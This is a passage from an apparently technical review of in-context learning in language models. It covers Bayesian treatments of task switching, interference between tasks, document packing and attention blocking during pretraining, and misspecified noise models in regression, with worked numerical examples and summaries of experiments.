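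Sun and Saparov (2025), in *Do Language Models Follow Occam's Razor?*, asked models to write hypotheses that explained facts about invented categories. One general hypothesis can sometimes replace several specific ones, as "all rodents are mammals" can replace separate claims about rats and squirrels. Models often explained every observation without finding the simplest set of hypotheses, and this gap remained in GPT-5.4 and o3, the strongest models tested. Some answers only repeated the observations. These results count against a general preference for simplicity, but they don't contradict the Markov chain results, because writing an explanation differs from predicting the next label.

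### Ambiguity that more examples cannot resolve

If the animal and the location in Tamkin and colleagues' sentences vary independently, each example after the first has an even chance of separating the two tasks, so five examples leave the task ambiguous only one time in 16. Theorems about concentration cover this case because evidence for the true task grows on average.

If a list of translations from English contains only words that Japanese and Chinese share, more words of the same kind will never show which language is meant. The heading "English to Japanese" would settle it immediately. A Bayesian reader can use that heading as evidence only if its prior covers instructions as well as tasks. A prior over whole documents could cover both, but priors over Gaussian regression weights or finite lists of regression tasks contain no instructions.

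Without a heading, even a Bayes-optimal predictor can only guess. In the opening example, its best single guess is 6, which is wrong half the time and always wrong for a user who meant squaring.

Sometimes people rely on a shared convention instead. When Tamkin and colleagues hid the name of the relevant feature, participants still answered correctly every time if the feature was negation, apparently because "not" stood out. Conventions about choosing examples can help too. If people use 2 as an input 20% of the time when demonstrating doubling but only 10% of the time when demonstrating squaring, each "2 → 4" multiplies the odds of doubling over squaring by two. Standard regression theory assumes that inputs are drawn independently of the task, which rules out this inference.

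## What happens when one document contains several tasks?

Dudley, Bi and colleagues (2026) note in *In-Context Learning Under Regime Change* that nearly all theories of in-context learning draw one task per sequence and keep it until the end. Xie and colleagues allow awkward transitions between examples, but the concept behind the examples stays the same.

Real text often changes task partway through. A forum page can contain a question about a recipe, a reply in another language and an argument about spelling. A textbook chapter alternates between explanations, worked examples and exercises. Someone chatting with a model may ask for a translation and then for help with algebra.

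During training, a model reads text in windows of fixed length, such as 2,048 or 8,192 tokens, and most web pages are shorter than that. *In-context Pretraining* (Shi, Min and colleagues, 2023) cites an estimate that fewer than 5% of documents in Common Crawl, a large archive of the web, exceed about 2,000 tokens. To fill a window, developers usually join randomly chosen documents, with a special token at the end of each. A page of code may therefore follow a news story, and the model can use the story when it predicts the code.

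A theorist could keep the assumption that each document has one task by treating the whole sequence of tasks as one large task. The hidden variable would then have to specify every point where the task changes, and priors over Gaussian weights or finite lists of tasks don't include tasks of this kind.

### A prior that allows switches

Suppose that the task changes with probability $h$ before each new example, and that a document leaving task $\tau'$ moves to $\tau$ with probability $q(\tau\mid\tau')$. Let $w_n(\tau)$ be the probability that example $n$ comes from task $\tau$, given the examples before it. The best forecast is $\sum_\tau w_n(\tau)P(x_n\mid\tau)$. Once $x_n$ appears, Bayes' rule updates the weights to

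$$\tilde w_n(\tau)=\frac{w_n(\tau)\,P(x_n\mid\tau)}{\sum_{\tau'}w_n(\tau')\,P(x_n\mid\tau')},$$

and allowing for a switch before the next example gives

$$w_{n+1}(\tau)=(1-h)\,\tilde w_n(\tau)+h\sum_{\tau'\ne\tau}\tilde w_n(\tau')\,q(\tau\mid\tau').$$

The first term covers staying on the same task, and the second covers switching to $\tau$ from another task. When $h=0$, this is the ordinary posterior. The update is exact Bayesian inference for any $h$, so the argument that links log loss to the posterior predictive also applies to documents that switch tasks.

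Suppose two tasks, A and B, are equally likely at the start, and each example has probability 0.9 under its own task and 0.1 under the other, which gives a likelihood ratio of 9. After ten examples of A, a reader who assumes the document contains a single task has odds of $9^{10}$, or about 3.5 billion to one, in favour of A. If the next examples all come from B, the reader needs ten of them to return to even odds and an eleventh to favour B.

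A reader with $h=0.05$ needs only two examples of B to favor B. After the ten examples of A, this reader gives A a probability of 0.993, which falls to 0.944 for the next example because the task might change, or odds of about 17 to one. The first example of B divides those odds by 9, which lowers A's probability to 0.65. After another small allowance for a switch, the second example raises B's probability to 0.84. A longer run of A would make little difference, because the odds for A before a new example can never exceed 0.95/0.05, or 19 to one.

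We can compare both readers with one who is told the task before every example. Over ten examples of A and eleven of B, the one-task reader's extra log loss is 22.6 nats, while the switching reader's is at most 4.7. If all 21 examples came from A, the one-task reader's extra loss would be 0.7 nats and the switching reader's at most 1.7. In this case, allowing for switches therefore adds at most about 1 nat of loss if the task stays the same and reduces the loss by at least about 18 nats if it changes.

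It also limits how certain a long prompt can make the reader about the next task. The switching reader never gives A a probability above 95% for the next example, so proofs that the posterior settles on one task no longer apply. With $h=0.5$, the two tasks would be equally likely before every example, whatever the earlier examples were.

### Networks trained on changing sources

In this example the reader knows both tasks in advance. If each switch instead introduces an unfamiliar coin or regression weight, the reader also has to work out which examples belong to the current task.

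Genewein and colleagues (2023) tested this by training several kinds of network on sequences of 256 coin flips in which the coin's bias changed at unmarked points. They chose priors over switching points for which exact Bayesian prediction is practical. Under one prior, a sequence switches at its midpoint with probability 1/2, and the same rule then applies to each half, each quarter and so on. The best training runs of the transformers and LSTMs came close to the exact predictor. Under another prior, every run of every network matched the exact predictor almost perfectly. When switches came at regular intervals, the networks learned when to expect them and predicted about as well as an algorithm that was given the switching points.

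The networks' predictions reflected when sources tended to change in training. When Genewein and colleagues drew segment lengths from a different distribution, networks trained on the midpoint prior did only slightly better than the exact algorithm for that prior, which no longer matched the data. The networks that had fitted the midpoint prior best seemed the least robust. All the segments were coin flips, and Genewein and colleagues describe extending the results to richer sources as speculative.

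Dudley and colleagues carried the idea over to regression. Their prompts had 30 examples, and the weight vector changed once, somewhere between the 10th and 20th. A reader who doesn't know where should average over the possible change points $k$:

$$\hat y=\sum_k\alpha_k\,\langle\mu_k,x\rangle,$$

where $\mu_k$ is the ridge regression estimate from the examples after $k$, and $\alpha_k$ is the posterior probability that the change came at $k$. Suppose there is one weight, with $x=1$ and unit variances as before, and ten labels averaging 2 precede two averaging −2. Ridge regression on all twelve gives $16/13\approx1.23$. A reader who knew where the change occurred would use only the last two and estimate $-4/3\approx-1.33$.

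GPT-2-style transformers trained on these sequences closely tracked the Bayesian average. At the change point, their error jumped to almost ten times its usual level, then fell over the next several examples. When the position codes marked the change point in advance, the transformer avoided this jump and matched ridge regression on the relevant examples.

Old examples can still help after the task changes, however. In one version, the new weights were roughly the old ones with their signs reversed, and the informed network used the earlier examples to predict the new task, as an ideal reader would. Tasks can also drift gradually. *Learning to Adapt* (Qin, Jiang and Zhu, 2026) shows that gated linear attention, which can learn to discount older examples, achieves lower error in that case.

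### Networks that never saw a switch

Rød, Streit and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Sticks*, trained models on prompts that each used a single function, then tested them on prompts that switched functions partway through. The functions were either linear (weighted sums of two inputs) or quadratic (weighted sums of the two inputs' squares). The test prompts had up to 20 linear examples, then up to 20 quadratic ones, then a quadratic query.

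They compared three training schedules. *Sequential* training used linear functions for the first half and quadratic functions for the second. *Mixed* training used only linear functions at first, then either linear or quadratic functions, chosen at random for each batch. *Random* training used this random choice from the start.

Under all three schedules, error on the quadratic query rose with the number of earlier linear examples. Additional quadratic examples reduced it, but each helped less than the one before. Without any linear examples, error was close to zero after more than two quadratic ones. Sequentially trained networks recovered fastest and randomly trained ones slowest. After many linear examples, extra quadratic examples hardly helped the randomly trained networks. Rød and colleagues call this weakness surprising, although their hypotheses had predicted it.

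Sequential training did well partly because the test query was quadratic and those networks had finished their training on quadratic functions. They did much worse when the order was reversed and the query was linear, which Rød and colleagues attribute to forgetting. The advantage of mixed over random training is harder to explain. The second half of mixed training uses the same distribution as random training, and a mixed network sees half as many quadratic prompts overall, yet it recovers better after a long run of linear examples.

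No function in the training prior fits a prompt with several examples of each kind, so Bayes' rule gives no prediction, as with the earlier sums of lines and sine waves. Dudley and colleagues' networks did well on switches that occurred in training. This suggests that the training data account for much of the interference, although the two experiments used different tasks.

These are very small models. All the training and testing took about 15 hours on one consumer graphics card, and Rød and colleagues warn against drawing quantitative conclusions about large language models.

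A label for the task could make switching between tasks easier. Tripuraneni, Doshi and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Can Transformers In-Context Learn Task Mixtures?*, found that instructions naming the family of functions made it easier for models to select that family from examples.

### Several tasks at once

Some prompts mix tasks throughout. In *Everything Everywhere All at Once*, Xiong, Cai and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-3.5, Llama-3 70B and Qwen-1.5 72B prompts containing 20 examples of each of three or four tasks, in random order. One set contained sums with answers in digits, English, French and Spanish. When the query was 91 + 83, Llama-3 gave the four correct answers probabilities of 52%, 22%, 13% and 11%. This *task superposition*, as they call it, appeared in all three models, although the probabilities were uneven and each model favoured different tasks.

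A one-task prior does not predict this kind of sharing. In the example with tasks A and B, a reader who assumed a single task would give odds of $9^8$, or about 43 million to one, in favour of A after seeing 24 examples of A and 16 of B. A reader who assumed that each example's task was drawn independently would give the next example a roughly 60% chance of coming from A.

Xiong and colleagues also trained a GPT-2 model with 86 million parameters on prompts that each demonstrated one task, such as copying the second character of a string. When they mixed examples of two tasks in one prompt, the probabilities the model gave to each task's answer roughly followed the proportions of the examples. The model had never seen a mixed prompt in training, so the training loss did not determine this behaviour.

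Weighting tasks by their share of the examples is sensible when tasks alternate at random, but it would cause interference after a switch. With ten examples of A followed by two of B, a model that did this would still give A a probability of 83%, while the switching reader with $h=0.05$ would give it about 20%.

Larger models in the Qwen-1.5 family, up to 14 billion parameters, matched the proportions more closely. Xiong and colleagues list it as a limitation that models settle on one task after the first token of an answer. But a correct predictor should also do this if each answer belongs to a single task, because an answer that begins with a French word is unlikely to come from the Spanish task.

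### Changes of task in conversations

In conversations, the user's request usually states the new task, so a reader shouldn't need several examples to notice the change. Gupta, Sheth and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Task Interference*, gave four chat models six completed turns of one task and then a question from another. These are the percentage changes in accuracy on abstract algebra questions, compared with asking the same questions without any earlier turns:

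| Earlier turns | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Llama 2 7B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra (no switch) | +16.2 | +0.3 | −1.4 | +32.9 |
| Summarization | −10.4 | −7.6 | −19.3 | −22.6 |
| Sentiment | +1.8 | −9.2 | −13.1 | +12.2 |
| Questions about tweets | −14.1 | −7.6 | −12.3 | −8.5 |

Most task switches lowered accuracy, but some raised it, and several estimates have wide margins of error. When the final question asked for the sentiment of a film review, most of the changes were under 3%. The drop in accuracy was only weakly related to how different the two tasks were. All four models are old, so we can't use these figures to judge how current systems handle task switches.

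The size of the effect also depends on the baseline. *Multimodal Task Interference* (2026) compares conversations that switch tasks with ones that keep to the same task. By that standard, GPT-3.5's accuracy after summarization was about 23% lower, because the baseline includes the benefit of relevant examples. Comparing with an empty history is a better test of whether old turns do harm.

### Which documents share a window?

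Packing is close to a natural experiment on task switches in real text, because developers can change which documents share a context window, or whether the model can attend across document boundaries, without changing the documents themselves.

Shi and colleagues put related documents together. They converted 235 million web documents into vectors, found each one's nearest neighbours, and arranged the whole collection in a path that visited every document once and usually moved between similar ones. They then cut the path into windows of 8,192 tokens and trained models with 0.3 to 7 billion parameters. On seven text classification datasets, with 32 examples in the prompt, the listed scores average 74.9%, compared with 70.1% for random packing. (The paper prints averages of 71.3% and 66.0%, which don't match its own scores, but the gain is about five points either way.)

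The main benefit was better use of context. Accuracy on factual questions rose on both datasets when the prompt included retrieved passages, but without them it stayed the same on one dataset and fell slightly on the other. Near-duplicates had to be removed first, since a model can predict a duplicate by copying.

Zhao, Qu and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing The Impact of Sequence Composition on Language Model Pre-Training*, added the opposite treatment, in which the model could use only earlier tokens from the same document. They trained models with 1.3 billion parameters on 150 billion tokens. The few-shot scores below are average accuracies on seven classification datasets, with 20 examples for the shorter window and 48 for the longer one. The factual scores are the percentages of questions the models answered exactly without supporting documents.

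| Training windows | Few-shot, 2K window | Few-shot, 8K window | Facts, 2K | Facts, 8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random documents | 63.5 | 62.4 | 10.3 | 8.0 |
| Documents from the same source | 65.0 | 66.0 | 11.1 | 7.9 |
| Related documents | 70.9 | 69.5 | 11.3 | 8.2 |
| Attention blocked between documents | 70.5 | 71.2 | 11.6 | 11.0 |

Shi and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues both found that related documents are better than random ones, though Zhao and colleagues present their findings as a disagreement. Shi and colleagues didn't test blocked attention. The last row is more surprising, because models that could never use one document to predict another learned from prompts about as well as models trained on related documents, or slightly better. The parallel structures within single documents apparently gave these models enough practice to learn from prompts.

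The switching prior helps to explain why blocking works. Randomly packed documents are independent, so an ideal reader would ignore everything before the latest end-of-document token. Blocking attention enforces this and costs nothing in achievable loss. Without it, a network has to learn to ignore the earlier text, and Zhao and colleagues found that theirs hadn't fully done so. Even 256 tokens into a new document, the models trained without blocking still directed 45–52% of their attention to the unrelated one before it. (Attention to a token doesn't prove that it affected the prediction.)

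Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SkyLadder*, repeated the comparison with models of up to 1 billion parameters. Blocking again did better than both random and related packing. They suggest this is partly because blocking shortens the context available to most tokens, since models trained with shorter windows did better under every packing method. With a window of 8,192 tokens, fewer than 1% of contexts reached full length. So not all of the gain from blocking can be treated as evidence that unrelated tasks interfere.

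Other developers have also reported gains from blocking. In *KORMo* (2025), which describes an open Korean language model, it raised average benchmark accuracy from 43.4% to 44.5%, and the developers adopted it for the final model. *Proxy Compression for Language Modeling* (2026) reports an improvement.

Blocking attention between documents hurts performance when neighbouring documents are informative. *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026) confirms that blocking helps with ordinary packing, but finds that attention across documents helps when they are related, such as news reports of the same event. For natural text, this held only when training repeated the data. *Effect of Document Packing on the Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning Capabilities* (2025) finds that packing improves a model's ability to combine facts without writing out the steps, and that the improvement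 disappears when attention stops at document boundaries.

Blocking also removes only the task switches that packing adds. A forum thread that moves from a recipe to an argument is still one document, and no special token marks the change. None of these experiments measures how often such changes occur, so they don't give a value of $h$ for web text. Estimating $h$ would require deciding where one task ends and the next begins, which is as hard as deciding how many tasks the web contains.

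## What happens when the noise model is wrong?

In regression theory, a *noise model* describes how labels depart from the values the task implies. The usual model adds an independent Gaussian error of known variance to every label. Theorists still use it, for example in the noisy setting of *Theory on Attention Dynamics for Out-of-Distribution In-Context Learning* (2026). Errors in web text look very different, so it matters how much a reader loses by assuming the wrong amount or kind of noise.

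### Too much or too little noise

Take the case of one weight, with $x=1$ and a prior variance of 1. Ridge regression divides the sum of the labels by $n+L$, where the penalty $L$ is the noise variance that the reader assumes. If the true variance is $s^2$, the estimate misses the true weight $w$ by

$$\hat w-w=\frac{\sum_i\epsilon_i-Lw}{n+L}.$$

The errors are independent and average to zero, so the expected squared error is

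$$\frac{L^2+ns^2}{(n+L)^2}.$$

The $L^2$ comes from pulling the estimate towards zero, and the $ns^2$ comes from the noise. The best penalty is $L=s^2$, which gives an error of $s^2/(n+s^2)$. Any other penalty adds

$$\frac{n(L-s^2)^2}{(n+L)^2(n+s^2)}.$$

In long prompts this extra error is about $(L-s^2)^2/n^2$, while the best possible error is about $s^2/n$. The cost of the wrong assumption therefore fades faster than the error itself:

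| Examples | Assumed 0.25, true 4 | Best for true 4 | Assumed 4, true 0.25 | Best for true 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.60 | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 0.89 | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.059 |
| 100 | 0.040 | 0.038 | 0.0038 | 0.0025 |

After one example, the reader who assumes too little noise does worse than always answering zero, which has an error of 1. The reader who assumes too much noise never does worse than that baseline, but can waste more of the evidence. After four examples, that reader's error is 4.5 times the lowest possible, compared with 1.8 times for the reader who assumes too little.

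With a finite task list, the same mistake makes the reader overconfident. The log odds between two tasks are the difference in their squared errors divided by $2s^2$, so assuming a noise variance of 0.25 instead of 4 makes them 16 times too large. For the list $\{0,3\}$ and four labels averaging 2, the correct odds in favour of 3 are about 4.5 to one, but the reader gets 26 billion to one. If the true weight is 3, four labels will average less than 1.5 about 7% of the time, and the reader will then usually be almost certain of the wrong task. Longer prompts correct this too, if the true task is on the list.

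More examples don't correct the reader's stated uncertainty. Even a reader who has found the exact weight still expects 95% of labels to fall within 1 of the forecast, when 95% actually fall within about 4. This adds an average of 6.1 nats of log loss per label, however long the prompt. The extra loss doesn't show up in regression papers that measure only squared error.

### Errors that more examples do not fix

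The fading in the table depends on the labels having independent errors. Suppose the errors of any two labels have a correlation of $\rho$, perhaps because the same person wrote all the labels. The noise term then grows from $ns^2$ to $ns^2+n(n-1)\rho s^2$, and the expected squared error approaches $\rho s^2$ instead of zero as $n$ grows. With a true variance of 4 and a correlation of 0.1, the reader who assumes a variance of 0.25 has an expected squared error of 0.43 after 100 examples, compared with 0.04 for independent noise.

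Errors that don't average to zero are worse still. Suppose the true weight is 2, but one label in ten is 20 because its writer used a different unit. The average label is then 3.8, and a reader who assumes Gaussian noise becomes increasingly certain of 3.8. According to *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (Jewson, 2026), a review of the statistical literature, under regularity conditions the posterior settles on the parameter whose distribution is closest to the true one in Kullback–Leibler divergence, and more data generally doesn't undo the effect of the wrong model.

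The closest allowed model may predict badly. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (Grünwald and van Ommen, 2014) discusses a reader who allows only for coins that land heads 20% or 80% of the time. We can treat these as two tasks, "heads" and "tails", with 20% of flips going against the task. Suppose the real coin lands heads 60% of the time, so the task is "heads" but 40% of flips go against it. The reader eventually settles on the 80% coin, which is the right task, but then has an average log loss of 1.12 bits per flip. That is worse than the 1 bit from always forecasting 50%, as the reader did before seeing any flips.

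If the coin is fair, the two tasks are equally far from the truth, but the posterior still doesn't stay balanced. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of the 80% coin by four, and each tail divides them by four. After 100 flips, there is a 37% chance that the numbers of heads and tails differ by at least ten, which gives odds of a million to one or more in favour of one task.

### Noise that depends on the input

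In these examples the closest model is wrong or inaccurate, but Grünwald and van Ommen (2017) study a case where it has exactly the right regression function and the posterior still takes a very long time to find it. Labels depend on four inputs, each with a weight of 0.1. The reader considers linear models with up to 50 inputs and assumes the noise has the same variance everywhere.

In the control condition, the noise variance is 1/40 and the assumption is correct. In the other condition, half the examples are noiseless, with every input and the label equal to zero, and the rest have noise of variance 1/20, so the average variance is still 1/40. The noiseless examples look harmless because they lie exactly on the correct function.

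Standard Bayesian inference did very well in the control condition, but with the easy examples it favoured models with too many inputs and was overconfident about its predictions. Up to about 100 examples, its squared error was roughly three times that of the best model. It eventually recovered, but took longer with 100 possible inputs than with 50. Grünwald and van Ommen suspect that it would never recover with an unlimited number of inputs, though they haven't proved this for regression.

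The complicated models all predict a label near zero when the inputs are zero, but they disagree elsewhere, so their average forecast is narrow at zero and wide at other inputs, much like the real noise. No single model on the list can produce this shape, because each is linear with constant noise. In one run, the average had a lower total log loss than the best single model until about 100 examples, even though most of the models in it were bad.

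If the reader's assumptions were right, the probability that the average beats the model that generated the data by $K$ nats would be at most $e^{-K}$. Grünwald and van Ommen saw a lead of more than 30 nats at around 90 examples, which would then have a probability of less than one in ten trillion. A low log loss therefore doesn't guarantee that a Bayesian reader has found the right task.

### Weakening the evidence

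Their repair raises the likelihood to a power $\eta$ between 0 and 1, which gives a *tempered posterior*:

$$p_\eta(\tau\mid\text{examples})\propto p(\tau)\,P(\text{examples}\mid\tau)^\eta.$$

At $\eta=1$ this is ordinary Bayesian inference, and at $\eta=0$ the reader learns nothing. If the noise is Gaussian with a known variance, tempering has the same effect on the posterior as dividing the assumed variance by $\eta$. The reader who assumed a variance of 0.25 instead of 4 could therefore correct both the ridge estimate and the inflated log odds with $\eta=1/16$.

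That calculation requires knowing the true variance, so Grünwald and van Ommen choose $\eta$ from the data with a method called SafeBayes. For each candidate $\eta$, the method goes through the examples in order and computes the tempered posterior from the earlier ones. It then records the expected log loss on the next label for a single model drawn at random from that posterior. SafeBayes picks the $\eta$ with the lowest total loss. Scoring the posterior's average forecast instead would favour values near 1, because that forecast scores well exactly when the individual models are bad.

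SafeBayes did far better than standard inference when half the examples were easy, and only slightly worse in the control condition. With the easy examples included, it needed about twice as many examples as in the control condition to reach the same accuracy, as expected, since the easy ones carry almost no information. In a related experiment with polynomials, it chose an $\eta$ of about 0.4 after 100 examples.

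Grünwald and van Ommen acknowledge choosing their example to cause trouble. The problem was smaller when the easy examples had a little noise, and one alternative prior avoided it until the share of easy examples increased. They also say in the supplementary material that tempering can't handle every kind of wrong model.

Tempering can't handle even a simple case like errors in units. It makes the reader approach 3.8 more slowly, but the posterior still settles there. Jewson describes two remedies for such outliers. One is a noise model with heavier tails, such as a Student-t distribution. With three degrees of freedom, a scale of 1 and noise of variance 1 in the other labels, the estimate would end up within 0.05 of the true weight, because this model treats the labels of 20 as rare outliers. The other remedy replaces the log likelihood with a loss that limits the influence of extreme labels.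 Even a Student-t's tails may be too light, and a new loss needs its own scale, which statisticians often set with another exponent like $\eta$.

Researchers have several ways to choose the exponent. One is to set it so that intervals cover the target parameter at their stated rate across repeated datasets. Jewson notes that a single exponent generally can't give the right uncertainty for every parameter at once.

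### Transformers and unfamiliar noise

If a transformer's training prompts vary in how noisy they are, the noise level is part of the task, and the transformer can infer it from the examples instead of assuming a fixed variance. Suppose the variance is equally likely to be 0.25 or 4, and four examples with $x=1$ have labels 0, 1, 3 and 4. The spread of the labels favours the larger variance by nearly four million to one. The estimate is then $8/(4+4)=1$, whereas assuming a variance of 0.25 would give about 1.9.

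Bai, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers as Statisticians*, trained a transformer on regression prompts with noise levels of 0.1 and 0.5. It came close to the best possible error at both levels, and after 20 examples in the prompt it did better overall than ridge regression with any single penalty. Transformers trained on only one noise level were nearly optimal at that level but worse at the other. The paper also proves that a transformer can fit ridge regression with several penalties on some of the prompt's examples, check the predictions on the rest, and use the penalty that works best, but it doesn't show that the trained transformer does this.

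Changes in the type of noise are harder to interpret. In *Exploring the Robustness of In-Context Learning with Noisy Labels*, Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2024) trained 12-layer transformers on noise-free regression with 20 inputs, then added six kinds of noise to the test prompts. The transformers did better than simple baselines such as least squares under Gaussian, uniform, exponential and Poisson noise. They failed under multiplicative noise, which scales each label by a random factor, and salt-and-pepper noise, which changes only some of the labels. Under these two kinds, they could do worse than always answering zero.

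Cheng and colleagues estimated, for each type of noise, the noise level $\sigma$ up to which the transformer did about as well as without noise. The limit was 0.45 for Gaussian noise and 0.23 for multiplicative noise, but multiplicative $\sigma$ is relative to the size of the label. Labels in this set-up have a variance of 20, so multiplying them by $1+\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ has a standard deviation of 0.23, gives errors of about $0.23\sqrt{20}\approx1.03$. Measured by the size of the errors, the transformer therefore tolerated more multiplicative noise than Gaussian noise. At $\sigma=1$, multiplicative errors are as large as the labels, so some of the failure probably comes from the amount of noise rather than its type. Ridge regression with the right penalty would also have been a fairer comparison than least squares, which is very unstable when the number of examples is close to the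 number of inputs.

Training with Gaussian noise helped when the test noise was above about 0.5. It did little harm on clean prompts except in the smallest network. A Bayesian predictor would also benefit from this training, because it makes noisy prompts part of the prior.

For classification, recent tests usually flip labels at random. *Symmetry Reveals Layerwise Dynamics* (2026) reports accuracy comparable to that of standard methods when 30% of the labels are wrong. In *Investigation into In-Context Learning Capabilities of Transformers* (2026), networks could fit the wrong labels in a prompt and still classify new inputs correctly, even with 40% of the labels flipped. When the query labels used in training were also noisy, accuracy on new tasks could fall to about 50%. The flips in these tests don't favour any particular wrong rule, so their effects tend to cancel out as prompts get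 longer.

Demir and Doğan (2025), in *Optimal Attention Temperature Improves the Robustness of In-Context Learning under Distribution Shift*, look for a correction that requires no retraining. A transformer divides its attention scores by a number called the attention temperature before turning them into weights, so a higher temperature spreads attention more evenly. In their simplified network, it also shrinks the forecast towards zero, much as a larger ridge penalty would. If only the noise changes between training and testing, the best temperature is approximately

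$$1+\frac{d+\sigma^2}{l}$$

for $d$ inputs, noise variance $\sigma^2$ and a prompt of $l-1$ examples plus the query. With $d=l=50$, raising the noise variance from 0 to 50, the variance of the noise-free labels, raises the best temperature from 2 to 3. With $l=5{,}000$, it rises only from 1.01 to 1.02. The correction therefore matters mainly in short prompts, like the wrong ridge penalty.

### Errors in networks trained on simulated data

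Prior-data fitted networks are transformers trained on a huge number of simulated datasets. They make predictions for a real table by reading it as a prompt. Developers choose the prior and noise model when they design the simulator, so a network may inherit any unrealistic assumptions about noise.

*How Well Do Prior-Data Fitted Networks Amortize Bayesian Inference?* (Hülskamp, Kobialka and colleagues, 2026) splits the error of a prior-data fitted network into three kinds. *Context error* is the error that even exact Bayesian inference makes because a finite dataset leaves the task uncertain. *Amortization error* is the gap between the network and exact inference. *Prior error* arises because real tasks differ from simulated ones. In the paper, a task includes the full distribution of labels, so a wrong noise model is a source of prior error.

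Compared with an oracle that knows the true distribution behind every dataset, the network's extra log loss is

$$\mathcal P+\lambda\,(\mathcal A+\mathcal C+\Gamma)+(1-\lambda)\,\mathcal O.$$

$\mathcal A$ and $\mathcal C$ are the amortization and context errors on simulated data. The other three terms make up the prior error. $\mathcal P$ is zero only if the simulator could have produced every real task. $\lambda$ is the share of real tasks that it could have produced, and $\Gamma$ is positive if those tasks are concentrated where the network does badly. On the remaining tasks, $\mathcal O$ compares the network with the closest task that the simulator can produce. It can be negative, because a network may generalize beyond its simulator.

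The share $\lambda$ treats small and large departures alike. If a simulator adds only Gaussian noise and real noise differs even slightly, $\lambda$ is zero, even though the simulated tasks might be excellent approximations. The size of the mismatch then appears in $\mathcal P$ and $\mathcal O$. Hülskamp and colleagues say that measuring the prior terms is still an open problem.

Their experiments concern amortization error. In the first, they generated labels with small random neural networks, for which a slow sampling method can approximate the exact Bayesian forecast. The trained transformer came very close to this forecast, and the gaps were largest at dataset sizes that were rare in training. They then trained several transformers independently on different simulated data. With more training datasets, the error due to limited data fell at roughly the expected rate, but the networks still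 disagreed on some predictions. Beyond about 10,000 datasets, the disagreement rate for one small model on real tables fell only from 9.1% to 7.6%.

Averaging the forecasts of separately trained networks reduced this part of the error. With eight full-size networks, the average did better than a typical member on all 38 classification and 13 regression datasets in a standard collection. But we can't expect averaging to remove a mistaken noise model that all eight networks learned from the same simulator. The closer each network comes to exact Bayesian inference, the more accurately it reproduces the simulator's assumptions.

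### What counts as noise in text?

A language model has no separate noise term. Next-token training fits whole documents, including their errors, so a model that fits its corpus well also learns which errors are common there. Its implicit noise model can still be wrong for a prompt whose errors differ from those in its training text. A theorist can also assume a noise model that doesn't match the errors in the corpus.

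Mistakes in text are rarely independent, because writers copy from one another and one person tends to repeat the same mistake. In the earlier example, the reader expects 70% of labels to follow the task and sees eight flipped ones. Treating them as independent multiplies the odds of the swapped task by about 880. If all eight are copies of one label, they provide only one label's worth of evidence, and the factor should be 7/3. Tempering with $\eta=1/8$ gives this factor, but the reader would have to know about the copying to choose that value.

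Demir and Doğan tested more realistic mistakes by giving Llama2-7B examples in which some science questions had wrong but relevant answers. Adjusting the attention temperature improved the model's accuracy, and the best temperature rose with the share of wrong answers. Plausible wrong answers are closer to real mistakes than Gaussian noise is, but the researchers still inserted them artificially.

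People disagree about some inputs more than others. Most would label a glowing film review as positive, but they may disagree about a lukewarm one. A reader who assumes all labels are equally reliable could learn from the easy reviews that labels are almost never wrong, then trust the labels of borderline reviews too much. This mix of easy and borderline reviews resembles the mix of noise-free and noisy examples on which standard Bayesian inference gave misleading results.

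Inconsistent formats produce errors that don't average to zero. If one page in ten gives weights in grams and the rest use kilograms, reading every number as kilograms makes the weights on that page too large by a factor of 1,000. A date such as 03/04 can mean March 4 or April 3, and a writer will probably use the same order throughout a page. The learner should therefore infer the format, which requires a prior that includes formats as well as tasks.

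Errors can also affect the inputs, as when a typo changes a word in the question. *Trapped by simplicity* (2026) studies transformers that learn logical rules from inputs with random bit flips, which it describes as a toy model of real noise. The rule that best predicts labels from corrupted inputs can differ from the rule that generated them. The paper suggests that minimizing next-token loss on natural text might therefore make it harder to learn precise concepts.

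Labels on sarcastic reviews may look like noise only because the reader is using the wrong rule. A negative label on "What a thrilling way to spend three hours" looks like an error to a reader who judges reviews by their positive words, but it is correct if the task is to decide whether the writer liked the film. Treating sarcasm as random noise would also ignore evidence, because a writer who has been sarcastic in five reviews will probably be sarcastic in the sixth.

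## Can artificial languages close the gap to natural text?

Researchers can't list the tasks in a web corpus or mark where each one ends, but they decide both when they design an artificial language. To inform a theory of language models, such a language should have known tasks, so that we can compare a network's predictions with correct inference. Researchers should also be able to change one statistical property at a time, and at least one result should carry over to real text. Xie and colleagues' GINC and Hahn and Goyal's random programs have known tasks and are easy to control, but networks trained on them can only handle prompts in the same artificial vocabulary.

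### Same statistics, different tasks

An artificial language can match the surface statistics of text, such as how often symbols and pairs of symbols occur, without matching its tasks. Suppose one source picks one of two coins at random for each sequence, where one coin lands heads 80% of the time and the other 20%. A second source starts with a fair flip and then repeats the previous result 68% of the time. Across many sequences, both sources produce heads half the time, and each pair of neighbouring results is as common in one as in the other. But only the first source has a task to infer, which is to identify the coin. After ten heads in a row, the probability of another head is 0.80 for the first source and 0.68 for the second.

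Longer-range statistics would distinguish these two sources, because flips far apart still match 68% of the time in the first. But long-range dependence doesn't always show that a task is present, since a single source with a long memory also produces it. Two sources can also have different statistics but the same tasks. For example, replacing every letter of English with a different symbol changes which symbols are common but leaves the tasks unchanged.

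Hu, Petty and colleagues (2025), in *Between Circuits and Chomsky*, tested whether surface statistics are enough for transfer. They trained small models on strings of brackets, then on web text. Every bracket had to close, but pairs could cross, as in "([)]". They also generated look-alike corpora that matched the frequencies of single brackets, pairs or triples but ignored the rule. Models trained first on the real bracket language predicted web text better than those trained first on any look-alike. Among the look-alikes, matching triples worked best and matching single brackets worst, so statistics accounted for part of the benefit and the rule added more. However, the rule was the same in every sequence, so the language has no task that varies between sequences.

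### A model trained only on random programs

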